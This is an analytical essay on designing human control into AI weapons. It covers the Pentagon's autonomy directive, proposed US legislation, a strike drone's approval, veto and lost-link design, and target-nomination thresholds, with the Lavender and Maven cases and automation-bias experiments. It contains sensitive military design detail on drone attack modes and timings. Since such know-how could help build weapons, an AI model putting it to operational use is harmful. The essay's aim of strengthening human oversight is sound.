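The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09. Beneath its broad call for appropriate human judgment, four narrower duties matter most to a supplier's engineers:

- The weapon completes its attacks within a period, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend.
- If it cannot, it ends the attack or obtains further input from the operator before continuing.
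- Trained operators can readily understand the interface, which shows the system's status and makes clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system.
- Operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

The directive does not set a maximum search time or define "readily understandable", which is reasonable in a policy that covers both guided missiles and ship defences. Each weapons programme has to settle details like these, and a company that developed its product before any ministry asked for it will already have settled many of them.

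The directive's definitions also affect how the Pentagon would treat the strike drone. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as such a group. An operator who picks out one column on a road is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an operator who tells the drone to attack any tank of a certain model inside a box on the map is using an autonomous one. The drone can do both, and the directive requires weapons with both modes to go through the review for autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve them before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The main exemptions are for certain defensive and non-lethal uses, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

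According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the 2012 version of the Pentagon's policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. The revised policy also covers only weapon systems, a gap that matters to suppliers of decision-support systems. Target-nomination software is probably excluded for that reason, although an officer using it needs time and a clear screen as much as a drone operator does.

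American policy may also change soon. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Democrats in Congress feared the administration wanted to weaken safety protocols and human input.

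Several senators have tried to put design rules into law, where the Pentagon could not change them alone. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO bill, on 8 June. It would bar a weapon from widening its own limits without explicit human authorisation and require the Pentagon to name an accountable commander for each attack or class of attacks. The Senate Armed Services Committee put different provisions into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that these would require operator supervision, a way to end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how the system selected targets. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

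The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the bill on 8 December. A supplier's lawyer should check which of the provisions remain in that text and which version of the directive is in force. The engineers can start before those checks are finished, because the directive and both Senate proposals call for limits, an understandable interface and a way to stop the system.

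### Listing the decisions from search to strike

A supplier can turn these duties into requirements by listing every decision between planning and impact and assigning each one to a person or to the software. For the strike drone in the mode that waits for approval, the list might look like this:

| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Where to search, and for how long | Commander | Before launch |
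| Which types of vehicle may be targets | Commander | Before launch |
| Which route to fly | Software | During the search |
| Which vehicles to show the operator | Software | During the search |
| Whether this vehicle is a lawful target and the likely civilian harm is acceptable | Operator, within the commander's orders | Before the attack run |
| Whether to start the attack run | Operator | Immediately afterwards |
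| Whether to call off the attack | Operator or software | While there is still time |
| Whether to look for another target | Operator | After an attack is called off |

Either the operator or the software can call off an attack, but only the operator can start one. A wrong attack may kill a family, whereas a wrong cancellation by the software leaves the enemy with a vehicle. That can still be serious when troops are depending on the strike, so the operator should see immediately when the software cancels.

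*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) offers a simple rule for dividing tasks between people and machines. People make every moral decision, meaning every decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy, and machines may only carry out moral decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo satisfies the rule because someone chose the target before launch. An uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is a much more doubtful case, and a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship is somewhere in between. The paper acknowledges that there is no sharp boundary and that experts will have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders. A strike drone ordered to attack "this truck, at this crossroads" has far less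 freedom than one ordered to attack "enemy vehicles".

Van Diggelen and colleagues write that asking people to make a decision without enough time or information is like a self-driving car suddenly handing control to the driver in difficult traffic.

The next items to specify are the bounds of place, time and target type. For one flight, the drone might be allowed to attack only the three types of vehicle on a list, inside the area the commander drew, and before 04:30. The drone has to enforce these bounds itself, since it may be out of contact when it reaches one. If the enemy jams satellite navigation and the drone can no longer fix its position to within, say, 50 metres, it should lose its permission to attack, because it can no longer determine whether it is inside the area.

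Approvals need limits too. A truck that was alone on an open road when the operator approved the attack may be next to a clinic three minutes later. The specification could make an approval expire after 30 seconds, or as soon as the truck has moved 100 metres. When the drone reaches any of its limits, the directive allows it either to end the attack or to request a decision from the operator. A request works only if the link is live and the operator has time to answer, so the drone has to end the attack if either condition fails.

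### When the link fails

The 2023 directive requires designers to guard against failures caused by jamming and degraded communications, among other causes, but it has no specific rule for a lost link. The HALO bill would bar an uncrewed weapon that lost contact from selecting and attacking any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The strike drone could finish its attack on an approved truck but could not search for another.

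Engineers need the specification to state how many seconds without a signal count as a lost link, because a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 90 metres in three seconds. It also has to state whether the drone circles, flies home or lands after losing the link, and whether it makes its warhead safe.

The hardest case is when the drone loses its link to the operator during the attack run. If the drone continues, nobody can cancel the attack when a bus pulls up beside the target, but if it breaks off, the enemy can defeat every attack with a jammer. The commander could choose between these rules before each flight, with breaking off as the default wherever civilians may be present. This is more work for the commander than a fixed rule, but no fixed rule would suit both the desert and a town.

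"Stop" also needs a definition. It could mean calling off the current attack, forbidding all further attacks, bringing the drone home or making the warhead safe. An operator under pressure should not have to remember which of these the stop button does. The screen should also confirm that the drone has received the command, since otherwise the operator may wrongly assume that the attack is over.

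### Recording who authorised what

The HALO bill would require records of the target data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions, in enough detail for a later review. For the strike drone, this means saving the picture the operator saw, the bounds in force at that moment, every change of mode, and when each command was sent and received.

When a person approves an attack, the log should identify the order that entitled them to approve attacks in that area at that time, as well as the account used. An entry such as "User 14 approved" shows only that somebody used an account. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical standards can establish that someone authorised an AI system to act in the technical sense, but not whose legal authority it acted under or whether anyone had validly granted that authority. Their paper is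 mainly about software agents working within and between organisations, but the same problem arises at a drone console.

### Patterns, properties and advance directives

Team design patterns show how work passes between people and machines, which the list of decisions does not. They are reusable templates, usually drawn as simple diagrams, for dividing a task that includes moral decisions. In one of the patterns that van Diggelen and colleagues describe, the machine does the routine work while a person watches and takes over when a moral question comes up. In another, the person settles the moral question beforehand and the machine follows that decision. A third combines the two, so that people decide as much as possible in advance and someone checks again at the moment of action. In a fourth, the machine detects that a situation is morally sensitive and hands it to a person, who then doesn't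 have to watch constantly, but this fails whenever the machine doesn't detect such a situation.

The choice between patterns is largely a trade-off between time to think and up-to-date information. For the drone, the combined pattern fits best, with bounds set before launch and approval given before the attack run. It also requires the engineers to specify the handover: what alerts the operator, what the operator needs to know by then, and how long the drone will wait for approval.

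Van Diggelen's team explored the problem with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Some soldiers said human control was important but should not mean approving many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. In response, the team added a requirement to limit how much the robots communicate with the soldiers. The trial was small, and it did not test the patterns, because the team had not yet chosen any. It still suggests that operators may do better with a few well-chosen decisions than with constant requests for permission.

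Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, wanted to make Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions usable by developers. They proposed four properties that a system should have, each of which gives the drone's designers something different to check:

| Property | Question for the strike drone |
|---|---|
| An explicit domain of morally significant situations in which the system should operate | Where may the drone attack, as well as where can it? |
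| Compatible representations of the situation in person and machine | Do the operator and the model mean the same thing by "military truck"? |
| Responsibility in proportion to a person's ability and authority to control the system | Could the operator who will answer for the attack have stopped it? |
| Explicit links between the machine's actions and people who know they are responsible | Which person's decision led to this attack, and did that person know it? |

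The first property extends an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads and weather in which the automation is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which it morally ought to work. For example, if a drone can recognise trucks in a crowded market, a technical specification alone would permit it to attack there, but a moral one would not. Engineers, designers and philosophers developed the properties by brainstorming, and illustrated them with automated cars and hiring software rather than weapons. The four properties are useful to check in a design review, but meeting them all does not prove that the operator has control.

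Some weapons are too fast, too slow or too numerous for anyone to supervise as they act. For these, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before deployment, the responsible commanders would work with the system in training, trials and simulation. They would slow down a fast system to consider each decision, speed up a slow one to make sense of its long patrols, and break a swarm's behaviour into parts a person can follow. They would then authorise a set of future actions in an explicit agreement, which investigators could examine if something went wrong.

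This adds deliberation that neither a pattern nor a list of properties guarantees, because the commander who signs has seen what the limits lead to and has not just drawn a box on a map. For the strike drone, a commander might watch fifty simulated attacks at a tenth of real speed, including some in which a car drives into view, before deciding where to permit the mode that attacks without approval. The supplier would have to provide a simulator accurate enough for the exercise to be worthwhile.

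The medical comparison is imperfect, however, because a patient accepts risks to their own body, whereas a commander accepts them on behalf of villagers who have not agreed to them. A medical directive also takes effect because the patient can no longer decide, but a commander can often still be reached by radio, so companies should not use Devitt's proposal as a reason to leave out a communications link that would have worked. Devitt also acknowledges that an agreement may not explain behaviour that nobody anticipated, and leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for this kind of authorisation.

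### A veto that comes too late

Suppose the drone's maker wants to let it begin its attack run automatically, with an operator watching who can veto the attack. The drone flies at 30 metres a second. The video reaches the operator after one second, the operator needs five seconds to decide, and the stop command takes another second to arrive. The distance the drone covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the total delay:

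30 × (1 + 5 + 1) = 210 metres

The recognition model, however, identifies vehicles reliably only within 150 metres, which the drone covers in five seconds. The operator sees the identified vehicle one second into that period and would decide at the sixth second. The stop command would arrive two seconds after the drone had hit the vehicle and exploded.

The distance needed is greater in practice, because the drone takes time to pull away after it receives a command. If that takes two seconds, it adds 60 metres, for a total of 270. Five seconds may also be only a typical decision time. If one operator in ten needs eight seconds, a design that works for that operator needs 360 metres. The specification should use the slower figure, which the supplier can get only by testing real operators.

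The tempting solution is to ask the operator to be quicker. With 150 metres available, one second of video delay, one for the command and two for pulling away, the operator would have one second left to decide. That fits the arithmetic but leaves no time for judgment. The other options change the drone or move the decision:

| Change | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the attack run | Below about 17 metres a second, the full nine seconds fit into 150 metres | The drone is easier to shoot down and may not be able to fly that slowly |
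| Identify vehicles from further away | Reliable identification at 270 metres gives the operator the full nine seconds | A better camera or model, with more weight and expense |
| Circle until the operator approves | The operator can take as long as necessary before the run starts | More fuel, more exposure to enemy fire and a need for a working link |
| Decide before launch | The attack no longer depends on a late veto | The information may be out of date by the time of the attack |

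Circling is probably the best of these for a target that stays where it is. The operator must approve the attack rather than veto it, so the drone does not attack if the operator delays or says nothing. But once the operator approves, the last 150 metres take only five seconds, which is too short for the operator to react to anything new that appears. The drone could also run its own check for people near the target, which could only cancel an attack. If the check takes a fifth of a second and pulling away takes two seconds, the drone could call off the attack as late as 66 metres from the target. The check would miss some people, so it should supplement the operator's decision rather than replace it.

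If the operator decides before launch, the drone's camera cannot inform the decision because it has not seen the target yet. The operator could choose a particular truck from recent satellite imagery. The drone would then remain semi-autonomous under the directive, provided that it can find that truck again and not merely one like it. If the order is to attack any truck of that type in the area, the drone is autonomous, and the limits on where and when it can attack must provide the control that the veto was supposed to provide.

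The original design would also fail the directive's definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon, even though a salesperson could truthfully say that the drone has a stop button and a person watching it. Under that definition, operators must be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

### What the limits cost

Limits like these can reduce military effectiveness, and the people who object to them have serious reasons. Van Diggelen and colleagues explain that armed forces want autonomy because links fail or the enemy jams them, some threats arrive too fast for people to respond, and there may be more machines than operators. In each case, a weapon that waits for a person may do nothing when its own side needs it. Van Diggelen and colleagues also ask whether it is moral to expose soldiers to direct fire because a robot could not meet a standard of human control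 in every possible situation. Companies face commercial pressure as well. Devitt quotes Anduril advertising its Lattice software as a way for people in uniform to "move with machine speed", and a company that sells speed will find it hard to sell a system that waits for human decisions.

The Pentagon's directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while achieving the mission. It rejects the idea that the safest weapon is one that never attacks.

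Many limits on a weapon do little to slow it down because people set them before the fighting starts. Goalkeeper, a naval gun system made by the defence company Thales, can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that crews use this mode only in open water, against fast missiles that are easy to identify and where falling debris does less harm. No one has to approve each shot, so the limit does not slow the gun down. A strike drone looking for parked trucks seldom needs to act as quickly, so its maker should not rely on the argument for speed used in missile defence.

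A check can also increase the number of enemy vehicles destroyed, because a drone that hits a farm truck is no longer available to hit a tank. Suppose that 100 drones would attack 90 correct targets and ten wrong ones without a check, and that operators would stop eight of the wrong attacks but also mistakenly stop five of the correct ones. The drones would then hit 85 correct targets, and 13 drones would still be in the air. If those attacked again with the same success rate, they would hit about 11 more, for a total of 96 instead of 90. But if the enemy shot down one drone in ten while it circled, the total would fall to about 86. The military effect of the check therefore depends on how accurately the operators judge targets and how dangerous it is to wait, and a supplier can estimate both.

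Van Diggelen and colleagues raise, but do not resolve, the problem that enemies may accept no limits. This possibility is a good argument for defences that can fire quickly at incoming weapons. It is a much weaker argument for letting a drone choose which trucks to attack in a town, because the enemy's lack of restraint does not make the drone identify targets more accurately. The duty to cancel an attack on a target that turns out to be civilian also applies however the enemy behaves.

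Some military disadvantages will remain after all these replies. A slower drone is easier to shoot down, and a drone that abandons its attack when it loses its link will sometimes spare a vehicle that is later used to kill soldiers. The buyer has to decide how much of this risk to accept, and the supplier should provide the figures for each design. The supplier should not sell the 30-metres-a-second version with the 150-metre camera as a drone that its operator can stop.

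## Designing displays and thresholds that make review possible

An officer using the target-nomination software has an advantage over the drone operator, because nobody attacks anything on the list until the officer approves it. But the officer can still approve every target without exercising any oversight.

Review improves targeting only if the officer refuses wrong targets more often than right ones. An officer who approves every target has no effect on which ones are struck. One who refuses a tenth of them at random reduces the number of strikes, but the remaining strikes are just as likely to be mistaken. The supplier influences how well the officer tells wrong targets from right ones through its design of the display and its choice of decision threshold. The threshold determines how many targets the officer sees and how many of them are wrong.

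### Why half the list can be wrong

Suppose the software examines 2,000 objects a day, of which 100 are military and 1,900 are civilian. At a fairly low threshold, it detects 90 per cent of the military objects and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the civilian ones. It therefore nominates 90 military objects and 95 civilian ones, so more than half of the 185 nominations the officers receive each day are wrong.

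The cause is the base rate, the share of all the objects that are military. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

share of nominations that are right = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here that is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or about 49 per cent. A supplier that advertises only *d* and *f* leaves out the figure an officer most needs. The supplier cannot calculate that figure without knowing where the buyer will use the product.

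At a stricter threshold, the system detects 75 per cent of the military objects and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the civilian ones. Four reviewers working eight hours each have 1,920 minutes between them.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nominations | 90 | 75 |
| Wrong nominations | 95 | 19 |
| Total nominations | 185 | 94 |
| Military objects missed | 10 | 25 |
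| Review time for each nomination | About 10 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Review time if volume rises tenfold | About 1 minute | About 2 minutes |

The stricter threshold removes 76 wrong nominations but also 15 real targets. This choice matters even with good reviewers. Suppose they refuse 80 per cent of the wrong nominations and 10 per cent of the right ones. With the looser threshold, they approve 81 real targets and 19 civilian objects. With the stricter threshold and no review, 19 civilian objects would also get through, along with 75 real targets. If the same reviewers work from the stricter list, they approve about 68 real targets and four civilian objects.

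"Wrong" here means only that the object is not military. The officer also has to consider who is near a real target and whether the attack would be proportionate, so ten minutes is less time than it seems.

A smaller share of nominations is correct when fewer of the objects are military. If only 20 of the 2,000 objects are military, the stricter threshold produces about 15 correct nominations and 20 wrong ones. A commander who finds this list too short might switch to the looser threshold, which would add three real targets and 79 civilian objects.

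### Lavender and the threshold on a slow day

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. One officer, whom the article calls B., said that on days without enough highly rated targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors were shouting for more. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list began to fill with police officers and civil defence workers.

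The officers said the army approved widespread use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found 90 per cent of them correctly linked to Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. But the sample measured the list's accuracy only at the threshold in use when staff drew it. Lowering the threshold adds people the system rated less likely to be militants, so the 90 per cent figure no longer applies.

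B. spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Lack of time does not fully explain why the check took only 20 seconds. B. reviewed "dozens" of these targets a day, and at that pace even 90 would take only half an hour. He may have had plenty of other work, but by his account the procedure did not require a longer check. A better display would have made little difference to an officer instructed only to check the target's sex.

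The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 that such systems are "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst must independently verify each target. Human Rights Watch (2024) found technical evidence for a system of this kind in a presentation and a book by Israeli officers, and reported that officers set the threshold. It could not document when or where the army used the system, or how much other intelligence the officers consulted. The Conversation notes that the Guardian's parallel report drew on the same six sources, so that report does not independently confirm the account.

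In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Their view conflicts with B.'s account of the 20 seconds but fits quite well with his account of the threshold. The six officers' testimony is credible evidence that some reviews were perfunctory, though it cannot establish how many. RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that a hurried review probably had several causes, including automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and tired analysts.

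### Who should set the threshold

The Israeli army developed Lavender itself, so it was both supplier and buyer. Where a company supplies the software, the buyer should choose the threshold, because it is a military policy choice and the buyer knows more about the base rate and how many reviewers are on duty.

But a free choice of threshold is dangerous if the person choosing cannot see its effects. A slider that runs from "fewer targets" to "more targets" would invite the behaviour B. described. The supplier can instead show the likely consequences next to each setting, such as "In an area like this one, expect about 185 nominations a day, 95 of them wrong, with ten minutes to review each." The supplier should update these estimates from the buyer's own results, because an old base rate would make them badly misleading.

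The supplier should also let users choose only thresholds it has tested. Each change could require a named commander's approval and a check of a new random sample of nominations before it takes effect. Checking 200 nominations would estimate the share that are wrong to within about seven percentage points. At ten minutes each, this would take four reviewers roughly a day, or longer if they had to find other intelligence to identify each object. The delay is useful because it prevents a commander who wants more targets by the evening from getting them by moving a slider.

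A buyer might reasonably object that the company is restricting the buyer's choices in wartime. The company can answer that it has no evidence about how the product performs outside the tested range, and offer to test further. It should not build in a stricter limit merely because it disagrees with the buyer about acceptable risk. If the disagreement is serious enough, the company can decline the sale.

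### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Even a sensible threshold lets through some wrong nominations, which people have to catch. Researchers have tested how well people catch such errors, mostly in studies of civilians doing simple tasks.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft in partly hidden images. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested.

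People who knew least about AI changed their answers after 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. This rose to 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. However, the figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to follow advice and only indirectly measure automation bias.

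*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming result. Participants saw eight images in succession, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

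When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent of the time in the second (423 participants). Accuracy fell from 72 per cent for initial answers to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 per cent, which is below chance, in the second. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military targeting. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, so they had no good way to discover that the robot was useless.

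In the newer study, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the image, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials analysed, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

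Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. The statistical model controls for practice scores, but the civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and none of the cadets was tired or under fire. The results are encouraging for young officers who can see the evidence for themselves, but they do not establish that a major in the twelfth hour of working through target lists would do as well.

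Cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of the trials and civilians in 45 per cent. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. An officer who often overrules the software is therefore not necessarily a careful reviewer.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military personnel facing ethical decisions, many participants doubted that a robot adviser had any moral understanding, and none reported following it blindly. This is only mildly reassuring, because although those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons, people don't always know what influenced them. An officer deciding whether a blurred shape is a truck also may not see this as a moral question.

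### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that grew out of the project Google left, has put target review under far greater pressure than any experiment has. It combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before the 2026 war with Iran, 20 people in an American unit used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

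O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and 13,000 within a month. Brian Hudson writes in a commentary, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), that Maven was behind almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

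Twenty-one officers could review a thousand targets in an eight-hour shift and spend ten minutes on each. A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, therefore does not prove that nobody reviewed them properly. Staff may also have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. To judge the quality of review, outsiders would need to know how many people did it, how long they spent and what they could see.

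The best-documented failure came on the first day, 28 February. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles hit the Shajaret Tayebe Primary School in Minab and killed 157 people, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg later investigated Maven's role. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, said that military records still labelled the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility and that Maven included it among its recommended targets.

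Bloomberg's sources also said that some staff at US Central Command had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. The system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role. It described Maven as informing a human decision to attack. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so the account rests on unnamed sources.

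If the account is right, a stricter threshold might not have saved the school, because the software can assign a high confidence score to a site that matches its record even when the record is wrong. An officer needed to see how old the record was and what the building looked like now.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The additional AI could help if it compares records with recent imagery. But if it relies on the same outdated database as the system it is checking, the two will agree, and an officer may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

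Suppliers sometimes promote AI targeting as a way to protect civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars into Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that the system had reduced civilian harm, and reports that harm rose after AI was introduced. Other changes in the campaign could have caused the increase, but a supplier that claims its system reduces civilian harm should be able to produce evidence that it does.

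### Showing the evidence and its age

Each entry in the target-nomination software should open with an image wide enough to show the surroundings, marked with its capture time. The officer should be able to reach the original image and earlier pictures of the site without leaving the screen. If an intelligence record contributed to the nomination, the display should give its source and the date somebody last confirmed it. The software could also withhold a building from the list until an analyst has checked it against recent imagery. This would slow down attacks on fixed sites, but the delay is unlikely to lose a target that cannot move.

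The experiments offer some indirect support for keeping the evidence in view. In the West Point trials, participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they seldom followed wrong advice. Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that had disappeared, and most changed their answer when the robot disagreed. The studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. In Holbrook's first experiment, however, participants who changed their answers had started out less confident (49 out of 100) than those who kept them (66). An officer who cannot check an image has good reason to feel unsure, and is then more likely to defer to the software.

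A score alone does not show uncertainty clearly. Officers may read "0.90" as a 90 per cent chance that the object is military, although it may mean only that the object resembles the military vehicles in the training images. At the looser threshold, about half of the nominations are wrong, whatever scores the display shows. A frequency would be clearer, such as "in last month's check, 51 of 100 nominations like this one were wrong". The supplier should calculate it for each type of object and terrain, since an average can hide that a model is excellent in the desert but poor in towns.

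Trained users seem able to use such information. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the source of advice as thoroughly tested, and 4.6 per cent when the researchers described it as still in testing. Similar civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment used a sentence about testing rather than an error rate. But a supplier should not assume that adding a warning will make an untrained reviewer more careful.

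### Explanations that increase misplaced trust

A display could include a few lines explaining why the software nominated each object. Human Rights Watch argues that users of such tools must be able to check how the software reached an output and what data it used. But an explanation can also lead people to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people with little background in AI. The review also found that the most effective designs encourage users to question an output and verify it independently.

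The language model in the target-nomination software could easily do harm by making a wrong label sound considered. Suppose the recognition model labels an excavator as a tank, and the software prompts the language model to explain why. It may write, "Tracked vehicle with a rotating upper body and a long forward projection, consistent with a main battle tank." Every detail is also true of the excavator. The explanation adds no evidence, because the software prompted the language model for reasons to support a label already assigned.

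A safer design would ask the language model to describe the image without telling it the label, and would show the officer any disagreement between the description and the label. It would outline each feature in the description on the image so that the officer can check it. It would also list missing features and other possible matches ("no gun barrel visible; also resembles an excavator"). The two models may still make the same mistake if they learned from similar images, so their agreement should be treated as only weak evidence that the label is correct.

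Plain wording is unlikely to be enough to stop reviewers from deferring to a machine. In Holbrook's second experiment, participants reversed their identifications 67.9 per cent of the time when a talkative humanoid robot disagreed, and nearly as often, 65.1 per cent, when a faceless machine disagreed through a text box. Since much of the evidence on explanations comes from civilian work, a supplier needs to test its own wording on military reviewers before relying on it.

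### Asking for the officer's judgement first

The display could show the image without a label and ask the officer what it contains, then reveal the software's label, score and explanation after the officer has answered. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they can rely on the machine. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced excessive trust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. They suggest that it might also help with decisions about killing, although target review is very different from meal planning.

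An independent first answer also does not guarantee that people will keep to their own judgment. Participants in both Holbrook's and Kahn's studies answered before they received any advice, and Holbrook's still deferred to it most of the time. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order helped. The first answer does create a record. If an officer identifies a bus, sees the label "missile launcher" and changes the answer, the software can request a second reviewer before anyone approves a strike.

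Even with the label hidden, officers know that the object is on a target list, which is a strong hint about what the label says. The supplier could mix in objects that the model did not nominate. Adding forty a day would raise the total from 185 to 225 and cut the time for each from about ten minutes to eight and a half. But officers could no longer assume that every image contained a target, and they might find some of the military objects the model had missed.

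Officers may also gradually start making the software's mistakes themselves. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 study of a non-military classification task, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An officer who has accepted the software's labels for months may sincerely see a tank in a new image where there is none. Regular practice on images whose contents are known from other evidence would help, provided the officers learn the right answers afterwards.

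### Limiting the length of the list

These features are of little use if the officer has only one minute for each review, so the supplier can build a limit on volume into the product. If the buyer decides that a proper review takes ten minutes, four reviewers can handle 192 nominations in a day, and the software should hold back the rest until more reviewers are available. If volume rose tenfold, ten-minute reviews would require almost 40 people at the looser threshold, or about 20 at the stricter one.

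Commanders may find such a limit intolerable during a major attack, when a delayed target might be a missile launcher about to fire. The software could allow a named commander to raise the limit for a fixed period and show the new review time on the screen, such as "1,850 nominations, one minute each." It should also put urgent targets first. A limit makes the ranking more important, because a person may never review the low-ranked entries. Ranking by score alone would put easily recognised vehicles ahead of more dangerous ones.

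A limit on volume cannot make officers pay attention, because an officer can leave an image open for nine minutes without examining it and then approve it. For the same reason, a forced delay before the approve button becomes active is a poor substitute for a manageable list, and officers with nothing to do during the delay will soon resent it.

More accurate software can make it harder for people to stay attentive. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. At the stricter threshold, four nominations in five are right, so officers might become less watchful than they would be with the looser list. This risk is a reason to keep giving them cases in which the correct answer is to refuse, rather than to loosen the threshold and show them more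 wrong targets.

### Making refusal as easy as approval

If approving a target takes one click but refusing it requires a two-minute written justification, refusing all 95 wrong nominations would take 190 minutes, a tenth of the reviewers' combined working day. Approving them would take almost no time, and officers would quickly notice the difference. The two choices should need the same effort, with neither selected in advance, and the display should include a third button for "not enough information". If the officer does nothing, the target should stay unapproved.

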